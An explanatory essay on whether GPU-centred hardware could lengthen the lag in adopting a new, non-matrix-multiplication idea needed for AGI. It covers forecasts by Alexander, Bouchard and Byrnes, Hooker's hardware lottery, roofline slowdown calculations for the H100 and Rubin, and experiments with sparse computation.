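# Could GPU-centred hardware delay the adoption of ideas needed for AGI?

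## The claim, and the argument for quick adoption that it answers

Today's leading AI systems run on accelerators, chips that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first made for video games. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another. Accelerators are fastest at dense matrix multiplication, the multiplication of full tables of numbers without skipping any entries. Large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, consist mostly of that operation, and the companies that train them have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on running it.

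Some researchers doubt that LLMs will ever amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do, and learn to do, the range of cognitive work that people can. They think AGI needs an idea that current systems lack. If they are right, the date of AGI depends on when somebody finds that idea and on the adoption lag, the time the idea then takes to get from a first working form to use at the largest scale. Many people expect this lag to be short because the data centres already exist. Others object that GPU-centred hardware could delay AGI, because an idea whose computation does not look like dense matrix multiplication might run so slowly on existing chips that years pass before anyone recognises it or can scale it up.

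### Alexander's argument for a short lag

The blogger Scott Alexander made the case for quick adoption in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He argues against people who hear that LLMs can never be AGI and conclude that AGI is too far off to worry about. For the sake of argument, he accepts the claim about LLMs but disputes the conclusion.

Alexander lists the main advances that led to modern LLMs, among them neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010 and, in 2017, the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. He then asks how far back the road to AGI would have to branch off. Two well-known sceptics, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, usually say that LLMs were the wrong turn. To guess how long a replacement might take, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years should last about *t* more. Nothing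 has matched the transformer in nine years, so the rule suggests a wait of about nine more. For deep learning, it suggests about sixteen. He also gives a 25% chance that an advance as big as the transformer arrives within three years, and one as big as deep learning within five. These figures fit the usual formula, in which the chance that the wait ends within *x* years is *x*/(*t* + *x*). Setting that to one quarter gives *x* = *t*/3, which is 3 years when *t* is 9 and a little over 5 when *t* is 16.

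All of this concerns when the new paradigm will be invented. Alexander addresses the delay before adoption in a parenthesis. He says that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but "most of that time was spent scaling up, and we've already scaled up". He argues that if someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any frontier lab (a company that trains the largest models) willing to bet on it can quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

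The forecast's dates depend heavily on that parenthesis, because a fixed adoption lag of *L* years makes every date *L* years later. The 25% point for a transformer-sized advance falls in 2029 with a lag near zero, but in 2034 with a lag of five years, when "late 2020s or early 2030s" is no longer a fair description.

The parenthesis has two problems. The smaller one is that Alexander's own list of landmarks includes training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, an idea that arrived in 2022, during the five years he attributes mostly to scaling. The larger one is that a new paradigm may need follow-up ideas of its own, and a large stock of chips would not supply them.

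The larger problem is the unstated premise that compute built for one kind of algorithm will serve another. "We've already scaled up" is true of dense matrix multiplication. According to *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* (2024), the big cloud companies are buying GPUs suited to a moderate degree of parallelism. Such chips work well for tasks that split into many simultaneous pieces which keep exchanging results, but not for strictly sequential tasks that branch often.

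Even an LLM can be closely tied to particular hardware. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that the Chinese lab DeepSeek designed part of its model around one generation of Nvidia GPUs, and that TPUs run it poorly. He also thinks that tuning the model, the low-level software and the chip together can combine several twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That figure is a pundit's rough estimate, but if it is anywhere near right, a new approach would have to compete without those gains against one that already has them.

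### Hooker's hardware lottery

The standard statement of the worry is *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). Sara Hooker, then at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. People who quote this definition tend to forget that it includes software. Hooker published a revised version of the paper in 2021.

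She mainly argues that a breakthrough needs many things to go right at once and fails if any one of them is missing. An idea's failure is therefore weak evidence against it. Her main example is neural networks. She says researchers had backpropagation, the procedure that trains these networks, by the 1960s, and that others rediscovered it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 researchers had combined it with the layered networks for images that later became famous. She says wide acceptance took another three decades.

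Hooker largely blames the hardware. The ordinary processors of the time executed instructions one at a time and fetched data from memory over a single channel. Multiplying large matrices overloaded that channel, so nobody could train a network with many layers, and the number of layers turned out to be what mattered. Most of the working specialised AI machines of the 1980s were suited to logic programming in languages such as LISP. In the 2000s, researchers repurposed the GPU for neural networks. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project, which needed 16,000 processor cores to learn to classify cats, with a paper published a year later, which reported doing the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

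The history is suggestive but not conclusive. The wait was nearer two decades than three if measured from 1989 to the image-recognition results of 2011 and 2012 that Hooker herself cites. Some of it was for more compute of any kind, and some was for data. Ordinary processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, and larger sets of labelled images arrived towards the end of that period. The cat comparison is better evidence because the compute existed but was in the wrong form.

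Hooker is worried about the future because she thinks specialised chips make it "far more costly to stray from accepted building blocks". When general-purpose processors improved every year, they sped up unusual ideas along with the usual ones. Accelerators speed up the operations that neural networks already use and do little for the rest. Chip makers optimise for models with known commercial uses, because a design is profitable only if it stays in use for more than about three years. Her example of a disadvantaged idea is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors and very badly on GPUs and TPUs. She concedes that the evidence is thin, because nobody can observe how an idea would have performed on hardware that does not exist.

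Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025), two researchers at Google DeepMind, have since updated the argument in *All in on MatMul?*. They describe a loop in which hardware favours certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies then build still more specialised chips for them. They also present the counterargument that improvements compound when everyone works on one kind of platform, and that deep learning may have won fairly, by getting better whenever people gave it more compute. On that view, the hardware lottery is over and no valuable idea lost. They think this has yet to be shown, and they would like accelerators to become more general.

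### The claim as five steps

None of these authors says that hardware will delay AGI. For that, five things have to be true together.

1. **An ingredient is missing.** LLMs, however large and refined, do not reach AGI without a further idea. If they do, nothing is waiting for better chips.
2. **Its computation suits GPUs badly.** The relevant quantity is the slowdown: how many times slower the computation runs on an accelerator than dense matrix multiplication with the same number of operations. Plenty of new ideas in AI have had a slowdown close to one.
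3. **Nobody can rewrite it cheaply.** Programmers routinely recast awkward problems as chains of matrix multiplications, and Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg point out that any problem recast in this way inherits decades of software tuning. They add that nobody has shown that all of intelligence can be recast like this.
4. **The slowdown exceeds the compute to spare.** Suppose a convincing demonstration would take a hundredth of a lab's compute at full speed. A slowdown of 30 is then an expense and nothing worse. If it would take half of the lab's compute, the same slowdown puts it out of reach.
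5. **Better software or chips take years.** Hooker's figures for a next-generation chip, from 2020, were two to three years and $30–80 million. A low-level program that makes the idea run well on existing chips might take far less time.

Alexander's argument survives if any one of these steps fails. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, granted the steps before it, should give the whole claim about a 33% chance. A one-in-three chance of several extra years would still matter a great deal to anyone planning around AGI. But most discussion of the hardware lottery argues only for the second step, which leaves the other steps unsupported.

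The first step is disputed. Alexander thinks LLMs still get better results with scale and that, while they do, labs will not risk much on anything else. But *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a blog essay of March 2026, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, betting that someone will find an architecture as big an improvement as the transformer was over its predecessors. Such an architecture could be better without being necessary for AGI. The transformer also fitted GPUs better than the networks it replaced.

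Surveys do not settle the matter either. One widely quoted result is that 76% of experts think the current paradigm is unlikely to lead to AGI. A commenter under *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* points out that most of those experts could still put the chance above 10%.

The most debated candidate is continual learning, which is learning that continues during use and has lasting effects. Readers debating Alexander's essay at Astral Codex Ten disagreed about it. One thinks it is the main bottleneck to large changes in science and the economy. Another suspects that the obstacle is by now mostly economic, because labs replace their models every few months and a model that kept learning would have to start over with each upgrade. If the second reader is right, labs could build continual learning but have not thought it worth the money.

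### Two kinds of delay

Hardware can delay an idea in two ways, which call for different remedies. In the first, people judge a good idea to be a failure. This happened to neural networks, whose advantage showed only with many layers. The machines of the day could not train networks that deep, so the experiments people could run were misleading. In the second, people know that the idea is good but cannot yet run it at scale. Hooker gives an example of this too: methods that shrink a trained network by removing individual connections. By 2020 researchers agreed that these methods worked, but the chips and standard software could not exploit them, and chip designers had begun to adapt.

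The second delay has a rough limit, because a lab that knows what it wants can hire programmers, order chips and estimate how long the work will take. The first has no such limit, because nobody pays to speed up an idea they believe has failed. The first delay also bears on a part of Alexander's argument that has nothing to do with the size of data centres. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while labs try the proposals they already have and see which one works. This assumes that a good proposal will look good when a lab tries it on GPUs for a few weeks, which might not be true of an idea with a slowdown of 50.

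### How long do new paradigms take?

In an October 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) made a general argument about adoption lag that is not specific to GPUs. He argued that some paradigm beyond LLMs will eventually do better, that nobody knows when, and that even if someone found it soon, it would almost certainly take more than seven years to get from conception to working AGI, partly because of the compute required. On a common estimate, the human brain performs about 10^18 operations a second, roughly the speed of each of the top three supercomputers. A large company can build such a machine, but most researchers with an unproven idea cannot get time on one.

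Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also doubts that LLMs will become AGI, answered with a thought experiment. He asked readers to imagine someone in 2018 predicting that a paradigm consisting of a paper or two would, within seven years, attract hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 papers and produce systems that pass doctoral qualifying exams and solve olympiad mathematics problems. The prediction would have sounded absurd, but it came true. Byrnes thinks a new paradigm could now develop even faster, because it would start with far more compute, better software and many more experts in running programs in parallel. His starting estimate was roughly even odds that it would take seven years or less.

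Bouchard still disagreed. LLMs were not AGI after seven years, and people who expected them to get there soon mostly expected it to take another two to seven, which makes nine to fourteen years even on the optimists' assumptions. Bouchard also gave other timelines. About forty years passed between backpropagation in 1970 (the date is disputed) and the breakthrough in image recognition. LeCun, who published his own plan for human-level AI in 2022, said in 2024 that carrying it out would take at least a decade and probably much more. When pressed for the reasoning behind "extremely unlikely", Bouchard called it an intuition from watching the field. Byrnes had the stronger argument on this point, because seven years is clearly within the range of reasonable guesses.

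Byrnes's case is weaker on the resources that a new paradigm would inherit. A commenter called titotal objected that today's tools are presumably tuned to the current paradigm, and that counting them all as a head start is like expecting the engineering behind Google's search engine to have made LLMs instantaneous. Byrnes conceded that some of the tools would carry over and others would not. He pointed out that people already use JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, for work other than deep learning, and he has said elsewhere that he expects GPUs to work well enough for the next paradigm. Bouchard accepted that general-purpose tools, such as those for packaging and deploying software, would carry over, but doubted that software written for deep learning would.

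People who expect quick adoption like to cite the transformer, which grew quickly from a paper to an industry. It is mostly dense matrix multiplication and ran well on GPUs from the start. People who expect delay like to cite neural networks before the GPU, which spread slowly because they didn't suit the available chips and hardly anyone was paying for chips that would suit them. Neither side mentions this difference between the examples. A new idea in the late 2020s could easily suit the chips badly but have a great deal of money behind it, and its adoption lag would then depend heavily on how bad the fit was.

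## What GPUs do well, and how to calculate what other computations lose

You can estimate how badly a computation fits a GPU before writing any code for it. The estimate uses the chip's specifications, which Nvidia publishes, and three facts about the computation: how much arithmetic it does, how much data it moves, and how many of its steps have to happen in order.

### How a GPU works

An ordinary processor (CPU) has a modest number of powerful cores, each of which can run its own program. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units. Nvidia's H100 chip has 16,896 of them, spread over 132 blocks (Nvidia, 2022). Each unit does one multiplication and addition per clock cycle, according to TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer*. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes the units as working in groups of 32, with every unit in a group carrying out the same instruction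 at the same moment on its own numbers.

Each block also contains four Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply small matrices and add up the results. They supply nearly all of the speed that Nvidia advertises. Nvidia's product page lists the H100's ordinary units at 67 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and its Tensor Cores at 1,979 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The Tensor Core figure assumes that the data contain zeros in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip half the work. For dense matrices it is about 990 trillion, or roughly 10^15. The speed doubles on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Neural networks tolerate the lost precision well, and Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg credit part of the gains in AI hardware to that tolerance.

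The numbers sit in separate memory chips beside the processor. The H100's memory holds 80 billion bytes and delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second. That is about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers a second, for Tensor Cores that can do 990 trillion operations a second. The mismatch arises because a memory cell takes tens of nanoseconds to respond, while a transistor switches in under one. SemiAnalysis, which makes this comparison, also notes that memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. The processor has faster memory on the chip, but the H100's main on-chip cache holds only 50 million bytes, and a large model takes up hundreds of billions of bytes.

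Google's TPUs divide the work in much the same way. Their matrix unit is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours, so the chip fetches a number once and uses it many times. The TPU's other arithmetic units are less flexible than a GPU's ordinary units, according to *How to Think About GPUs*. An idea that runs badly on GPUs will therefore probably run no better on TPUs.

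### Why dense matrix multiplication suits the chip

Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about two billion operations but only two million input numbers. Each input is used in a thousand multiplications, so one slow fetch from memory supports a lot of fast arithmetic.

The measure of this is arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations performed for each byte that moves to or from memory. Austin and colleagues, in How to Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook from Google DeepMind, work it out for two cases. A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results. It uses each number once, and with 16-bit numbers its intensity is about half an operation per byte, however long the lists are. A layer of a neural network multiplies a table of weights, the numbers that training sets, by a batch of inputs. If the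 table has *D* rows and *F* columns and the batch has *B* inputs, the intensity is

*BDF* / (*BD* + *DF* + *BF*)

which is close to *B* when the batch is much smaller than the table. Doubling the batch doubles the arithmetic but hardly changes the number of bytes, because most of them are weights and the chip loads those once for the whole batch.

### The roofline formula

A computation cannot run faster than the arithmetic units allow, and it cannot run faster than memory can supply it. Engineers combine the two limits in the roofline formula:

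**attainable speed = min(peak speed, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)**

On a graph of speed against intensity, this formula gives a slope that rises until it meets a flat roof. They meet where intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth, a ratio that ATPESC (2026), a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory, calls the machine balance. Below that intensity, arithmetic units stand idle. The formula is standard, and OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool*, a program for diagnosing slow code on TPUs and GPUs, uses it to draw its charts.

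For the H100 and 16-bit numbers, the balance is 0.99 × 10^15 divided by 3.35 × 10^12, or 295 operations per byte. A network layer therefore needs a batch of about 300 inputs to keep the chip busy. Even then, Austin and colleagues say, H100s usually manage 80–85% of their peak.

Now take a one-byte weight that the chip loads, uses once and discards. It supports one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is 2 and the attainable speed is 6.7 trillion operations a second. The H100's peak on 8-bit numbers is 1,979 trillion. The computation reaches 0.34% of that, a slowdown of about 295. (A two-byte weight gives the same slowdown, since both the intensity and the peak are half as large.)

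For example, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights barely fits on an H100. To generate each token (a word or piece of a word), the chip has to read every weight. Reading them takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds.

### Whether the gap is widening

Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU is Rubin, which Nvidia lists as in full production. Its published figures, all for dense matrices, can be compared directly with the H100's.

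| | H100 | Rubin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix speed, 8-bit (trillion operations/s) | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8× |
| Matrix speed, 16-bit (trillion operations/s) | 990 | 4,000 | 4.0× |
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | 67 | 130 | 1.9× |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | 3.35 | 19.2 | 5.7× |
| Operations per byte to stay busy, 8-bit | 591 | 911 | 1.5× |
| Operations per byte to stay busy, 16-bit | 295 | 208 | 0.7× |

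The gap between memory and arithmetic has narrowed at 16 bits but widened at 8 bits. Using each weight only once now slows the GPU by a factor of 208 at 16 bits and 456 at 8 bits. Blackwell, the generation in between, needed 625 operations per byte, based on the 8-bit figures in CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*. Memory bandwidth is the least certain number here. Earlier in 2026 Nvidia was promising up to 22 trillion bytes a second for Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. At that speed the 8-bit balance would be 795 operations per byte.

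The row for ordinary arithmetic matters more for new ideas. A computation that cannot use the Tensor Cores runs about 30 times slower than 8-bit matrix multiplication on the H100 and about 135 times slower on Rubin, even if it needs little data from memory. Rubin is even slower than the H100 at some kinds of arithmetic. Tom's Hardware lists 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second for Rubin, compared with nearly 2,000 trillion for the H100.

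Unusual ideas can run faster on newer chips even when their slowdown relative to matrix multiplication grows. A computation that uses each weight once gets 6.7 trillion operations a second on an H100 and 38 trillion on Rubin. But a researcher whose idea is made of matrix multiplications gets a larger speedup, and that could affect who gets funding.

### Other ways to lose speed

The roofline formula assumes that memory delivers data at full bandwidth and that every arithmetic unit has useful work to do. Both assumptions can fail outside dense matrix multiplication. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) finds that even for mainstream networks, peak arithmetic speed alone is rarely the limit.

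Irregular memory access lowers effective bandwidth. Memory transfers data in blocks, and a program reaches the advertised bandwidth only when it reads long runs of neighbouring numbers. If it needs only 4 bytes of each 64-byte block, the effective bandwidth falls to a sixteenth of the advertised figure. A program that follows links through a large web of stored facts makes reads like these at almost every step. Many networks modelled on the brain would too, because each cell sends signals to scattered others.

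Branching wastes arithmetic units when threads in the same group take different branches. Suppose a GPU plays 32 board games at once, one per thread of a group, and half the positions need one rule and half need another. The group runs one rule and then the other, with half the units idle each time, so the work takes about twice as long as it would if every position needed the same rule. In the worst case, with 32 different rules of equal length, it takes 32 times as long.

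Extra arithmetic units do not help when each step depends on the one before. If each lookup in memory gives the address of the next, a million lookups at 50 nanoseconds each take 50 milliseconds, on one arithmetic unit or on sixteen thousand. Software also adds delays. A GPU program runs as a series of kernels, low-level programs that each carry out one operation, and *Why Measuring Time is Not Enough* reports that launching even the smallest takes about 10 microseconds. An H100 could do ten billion arithmetic operations in that time. A step with only a hundred million arithmetic operations would therefore run about 100 times slower if it needed its own launch and no other work could overlap with that launch.

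Programmers can often avoid this loss by fusing many small steps into one kernel. The same article treats launch overhead as negligible over a full training run, where each kernel does a lot of work. Rubin also reduces some of the waiting. On Blackwell, a kernel could have to wait for the whole previous kernel to finish, but on Rubin it can start on each part as soon as that part is ready.

Small batches bring back the problem of loading a weight and using it only once. This rarely happens during training, because the batch size that matters is the number of tokens, and a single long document can supply thousands. When an LLM writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, so a model serving one person has a batch of one. Companies avoid this by serving hundreds of people together with one copy of the weights, though Xu and colleagues note that large batches can make each person wait longer.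 A robot or a car doesn't have many users whose requests can be combined. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*, find that repeatedly loading the weights accounts for most of the delay on such devices.

Batching also doesn't help if every input needs its own weights. For this case, Austin and colleagues calculate an intensity of about 2 with one-byte numbers, whatever the batch size, so memory is always the limit. Newer chips also run small matrices less efficiently. According to *How to Think About GPUs*, one group of threads could keep a Tensor Core supplied with data two generations before Blackwell, but on Blackwell it takes two whole blocks of threads.

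A computation too big for one chip can be limited by how fast chips exchange data. The H100's direct links to other GPUs carry 0.9 trillion bytes a second, about a quarter of its memory bandwidth. Rubin's direct links carry 3 trillion, and its connection to the wider network carries 0.45 trillion. To use all of Rubin's capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, a computation would have to do about 39,000 operations for every byte it sends over the wider network.

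Large matrices can meet these demands. In an example from Austin and colleagues, two TPUs split a multiplication over a slow link and still run at full speed if the dimension they divide is longer than 8,755. Jouppi, an architect of Google's TPUs, reports 99% scaling efficiency on three-quarters of workloads with up to about 3,000 chips. A network whose parts exchange small messages at every step would do far worse on the same machines.

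### A procedure for a new idea

Arithmetic, memory traffic and communication can usually overlap, so the slowest of them determines the running time and these losses do not simply multiply together. This gives a short procedure for calculating the total loss.

1. **Count the operations.** Separate the ones that Tensor Cores can do from the rest, and divide each by the speed of the units that will do them. If threads branch, multiply the time by the number of paths that a group has to run one after another.
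2. **Count the bytes.** Include the unused parts of every block, and leave out data that stays in the on-chip cache. Divide by the memory bandwidth. Do the same for bytes that travel between chips, using the speed of the links.
3. **Find the longest chain of dependent steps.** Multiply its length by the least time that one step can take: about 10 microseconds if each step is a separate kernel, or tens of nanoseconds if each is a read from main memory.
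4. **Compute the slowdown.** Take the largest of these times and divide it by the time that dense matrix multiplication would need for the same number of operations.

The estimate takes the largest of the four separate times. If nothing overlaps, the true time is their sum, so the estimate can be too low by at most a factor of four, provided the counts are right.

Suppose an algorithm runs for 1,000 steps in strict order. Each step reads 100 million stored 4-byte numbers, too many for the cache, and does one multiplication and one addition with each. An H100 could do these 2 × 10^11 operations in 0.2 milliseconds if they were 16-bit matrix multiplication, but its ordinary arithmetic units take 3 milliseconds. The thousand kernel launches take 10 milliseconds. Reading the numbers takes longest, at 119 milliseconds if they are side by side in memory, which makes the algorithm about 600 times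 slower than matrix multiplication. If the numbers are scattered, one to a 64-byte block, it is about 9,500 times slower.

The procedure also shows where to look for a remedy. In this example, memory traffic accounts for nearly all of the time, and the long chain of steps for only a small part. If a programmer can store the numbers side by side and run 32 inputs through the same numbers at once, the arithmetic grows 32-fold, the traffic stays about the same, and the slowdown drops to between 18 and 35, depending on how much of the work overlaps. Getting below about 15 would require recasting the work as matrix multiplication or using chips with a different balance of memory and arithmetic.

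An 18-fold slowdown is still very large by the standards of people who design commercial models. Google Cloud's guide *Scale a model on TPUs* treats a 20% gain on benchmarks as irrelevant if it reduces roofline efficiency by 20%.

The slowdown compares equal numbers of operations, but a new idea may need far fewer. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg give the example of k-d trees, which find the stored items most similar to a query without checking them all. They credit k-d trees with a speed-up comparable to the 30,000-fold gain from four decades of better chips. Searching a tree involves branching and jumping around in memory, both of which GPUs do badly. But an idea with a slowdown of 300 still takes only about a third as long as the method it replaces if it needs a thousandth of the operations.

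## If the idea needs sparse computation

A computation is sparse when most of its values are zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so a program that skips the zeros could do the same job with far less arithmetic. The usual inspiration is the human brain, where each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others and is inactive most of the time. If the idea AGI needs is sparse in this way, its prospects on GPUs depend on whether skipping the zeros saves more time than it takes.

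The zeros in a neural network can be in the weights, where a zero means that two neurons have no connection, or in the activations, the numbers that neurons output for a particular input. Either kind of sparsity can be unstructured, meaning that any value may be zero, or structured, meaning that the zeros follow a rule the programmer can rely on. The rule might be that two of every four neighbouring values are zero, or that whole blocks switch off together.

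### Why skipping zeros can cost more than multiplying by them

A program that skips scattered zeros has to store the position of every value it keeps. It usually cannot use the Tensor Cores, so it runs on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. If some rows of a matrix have more nonzero values than others, the threads processing the rows with fewer values wait for the rest.

For example, take a table of 10,000 by 10,000 weights on an H100, with 16-bit numbers and a 16-bit position for each nonzero weight. The sparse version takes up four bytes for each weight it keeps, and the dense version takes up two bytes for every weight. The roofline formula then gives these times in microseconds, if everything runs at its advertised speed:

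| | 1,000 inputs together | One input |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, multiplying every weight | 202 | 60 |
| Sparse, 50% zeros | 1,493 | 60 |
| Sparse, 90% zeros | 299 | 12 |
| Sparse, 95% zeros | 149 | 6 |
| Sparse, 99% zeros | 30 | 1 |

With one input, memory traffic determines the running time, and the sparse version is faster once more than half of the weights are zero. With 1,000 inputs, arithmetic determines the running time. The ordinary units are about 15 times slower than the Tensor Cores, so skipping zeros is faster only if more than 93% of the weights are zero. For Rubin, the same calculation gives a threshold of 97% zeros for 16-bit numbers and above 99% for 8-bit numbers. Real programs need even more zeros, because ordinary units rarely reach full speed on scattered data.

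Sparse activations are also harder to exploit in batches, because each input silences a different set of neurons. A program can avoid loading a neuron's weights only if the neuron is silent for every input in the batch. Suppose each neuron is silent 90% of the time, independently of the others. For one input, the chip loads 10% of the weights. For a batch of 32, it loads 1 − 0.9^32, or about 97%. Real neurons are not independent, so the chip loads fewer weights than this in practice, but batching still reduces the savings from sparse activations.

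### What happened when people tried it

The best-known success with unstructured sparsity was on a CPU. *SLIDE* (Chen, Medini and colleagues, 2019) uses hashing to choose which neurons to compute. Its hash functions tend to give similar lists of numbers the same code. The program stores each neuron under the code of its weights, then computes each input's code and looks up the neurons stored under it. These neurons are likely to respond strongly to the input, and the program treats all the others as zero.

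One test of SLIDE used a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to recommend products from Amazon data with 670,091 possible outputs. The output layer accounted for over 99% of the computation, and SLIDE computed only about 3,000 of its neurons per input. Training took about 2 hours on 44 CPU cores. The dense version took 5.5 hours on a V100, then a top Nvidia GPU, and reached the same accuracy at each step. Better use of the CPU's memory later raised SLIDE's speedup over the GPU from 2.7 to 3.5 times. On a second, smaller dataset, SLIDE was 1.8 times faster than the GPU. In a 2021 follow-up, *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs*, Daghaghi and colleagues reported up to another sevenfold speedup on the same hardware.

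This shows that a clever sparse algorithm can beat a GPU, but the network was about as favourable as possible, since few networks have one enormous layer in which 99.5% of the neurons don't matter. Even there, SLIDE cut the arithmetic in the output layer roughly 220-fold but ran less than four times as fast. The choice of neurons also mattered, because when Chen and colleagues picked outputs at random instead, they had to compute about 20% of them to get decent accuracy.

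CPUs have not shown the same advantage on language models. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) covers sparse activations in the feed-forward layers of a model with 5.8 billion weights. These layers process each token separately and hold most of a typical model's weights. With 90% of activations at zero, skipping the zeros made the layers run 1.53 times faster on a CPU and 2.06 times faster on a GPU.

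At 90% zeros, skipping all the work on zeros would make the layer ten times faster. Much of the shortfall comes from the design of the layer, which has three weight tables of equal size. The chip has to use all of the first table to find out which neurons are active, so it can only save work on the other two. This limits the speedup to three at most, and to 2.5 at 90% zeros. A redesigned layer with a much smaller first table reached a speedup of 3.31 at 90% zeros and 3.90 at 95%. These tests used 32-bit numbers, and the gain may be smaller at 16 bits, where Tensor Cores speed up dense multiplication more. If feed-forward layers take half of the model's running time, a 3.31-fold gain there makes the whole model about 1.5 times faster.

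Since the Ampere generation of 2020, Nvidia's Tensor Cores have been able to skip zeros in a fixed pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. The doubled speeds on Nvidia's product pages come from this pattern. According to *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026), more than 90% of a language model's activations can be zero without any particular loss, given the right activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its output. But the pattern lets the chip skip only half of the values, so if 90% are zero, four out of five of the multiplications it still does are wasted on zeros.

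Scattered zeros don't fit neatly into the pattern either. If half of the weights are zero at random, about 5 in every 16 groups of four have more than two nonzero weights. About 19% of the nonzero weights then have no slot, and an equal number of slots stay empty. This case matters because engineers can usually remove only about 50% of a language model's weights without hurting it, according to Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*. They report that no existing sparse kernel for GPUs could beat dense multiplication at this level.

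Lu and colleagues got around this by splitting the weights into three layers. The first fits the 2:4 pattern and runs on the Tensor Cores, the second stores positions in a compressed form that the chip can decode with little work, and a small third layer keeps the answer correct. Their kernel ran up to 1.64 times faster than the previous best sparse kernel, and their full system up to 1.41 times faster than an earlier one. Both comparisons were with other sparse systems, so neither figure measures a gain over dense multiplication. Skipping half of the arithmetic could at most double the speed of dense multiplication.

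*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) introduces H100 kernels that use sparse activations, both for training and for running models. For each token, the kernels store the first table's nonzero outputs and their positions in a short list, then use that list to decide which parts of the other two tables to multiply. Unstructured sparsity on GPUs is improving, though slowly. The published gains are mostly factors of two to four, while the proportion of zeros seems to allow a factor of ten.

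### Sparsity that fits the chip

Coarser sparsity has had much more success in language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward layer consists of many separate blocks called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to a few of them. Every expert is an ordinary dense layer, so the Tensor Cores run it at full speed. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for each token.

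The chip still needs a large batch, and using experts makes the required batch larger. V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so each expert processes one token in 32 on average. An H100 needs about 300 inputs per weight table to stay busy, so the whole batch needs about 9,600 tokens. A batch that size is easy to fill in training or for a company with many users, but not for a robot, which would also have to store all 671 billion weights to use 37 billion for each token.

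Designers have done something similar to attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with the tokens before it. In a text of 64,000 tokens, attention compares the last token with all the others, although few of them matter. A program could look up only those few, but then it would have to read from scattered places in memory. Native Sparse Attention, which Yuan, Gao and colleagues at DeepSeek published in February 2025, picks whole blocks of neighbouring tokens instead. The model reads summaries of all the text, then the full contents of the blocks that look most relevant, along with the latest tokens. On texts of 64,000 tokens, the DeepSeek team reported computing outputs up to 9 times as fast and running the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to change the weights, up to 6 times as fast.

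Seven months later, DeepSeek went back to choosing individual tokens. In its V3.2-Exp model, a small, low-precision scoring step rates all earlier tokens, and full attention then uses about 2,000 of them. DeepSeek released the kernels with the model and cut its prices by more than half. This is a good example of a short adoption lag, at a lab that knew what it wanted and could write its own kernels. It is weaker evidence about scattered sparsity, because the stored data for one token is about a thousand adjacent bytes. GPUs handle reads of that size easily, but not reads of a single weight.

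Sparse attention and experts also reduce different parts of a model's computation. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* points out that the computation for attention grows in proportion to the width of the model, while the computation for the feed-forward layers grows with the square of the width. Wide models therefore depend more on experts, and models that process very long texts depend more on sparse attention.

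Coarse forms of sparsity, such as mixture-of-experts models, give up control over individual connections. Inside a chosen expert, the chip multiplies by every weight whether or not it matters, and the router can choose only between blocks that the designer laid out in advance. This is fine if sparsity is only a way of saving arithmetic. But if the missing ingredient were a learning rule that grows and removes single connections, as brains do, the success of a mixture-of-experts model would be little evidence for or against that rule.

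### A network as sparse as the brain

A network as sparse as the brain is the hardest case for GPUs, and the most useful argument about it is in the comments under a blog post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023). In the post, Steven Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level AGI at human speed, once people had known the algorithm for a few years. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. Byrnes assumed that each synapse carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second and that each signal counts as one arithmetic operation. That gives at most 10^14 operations a second, and the card does 0.83 × 10^14.

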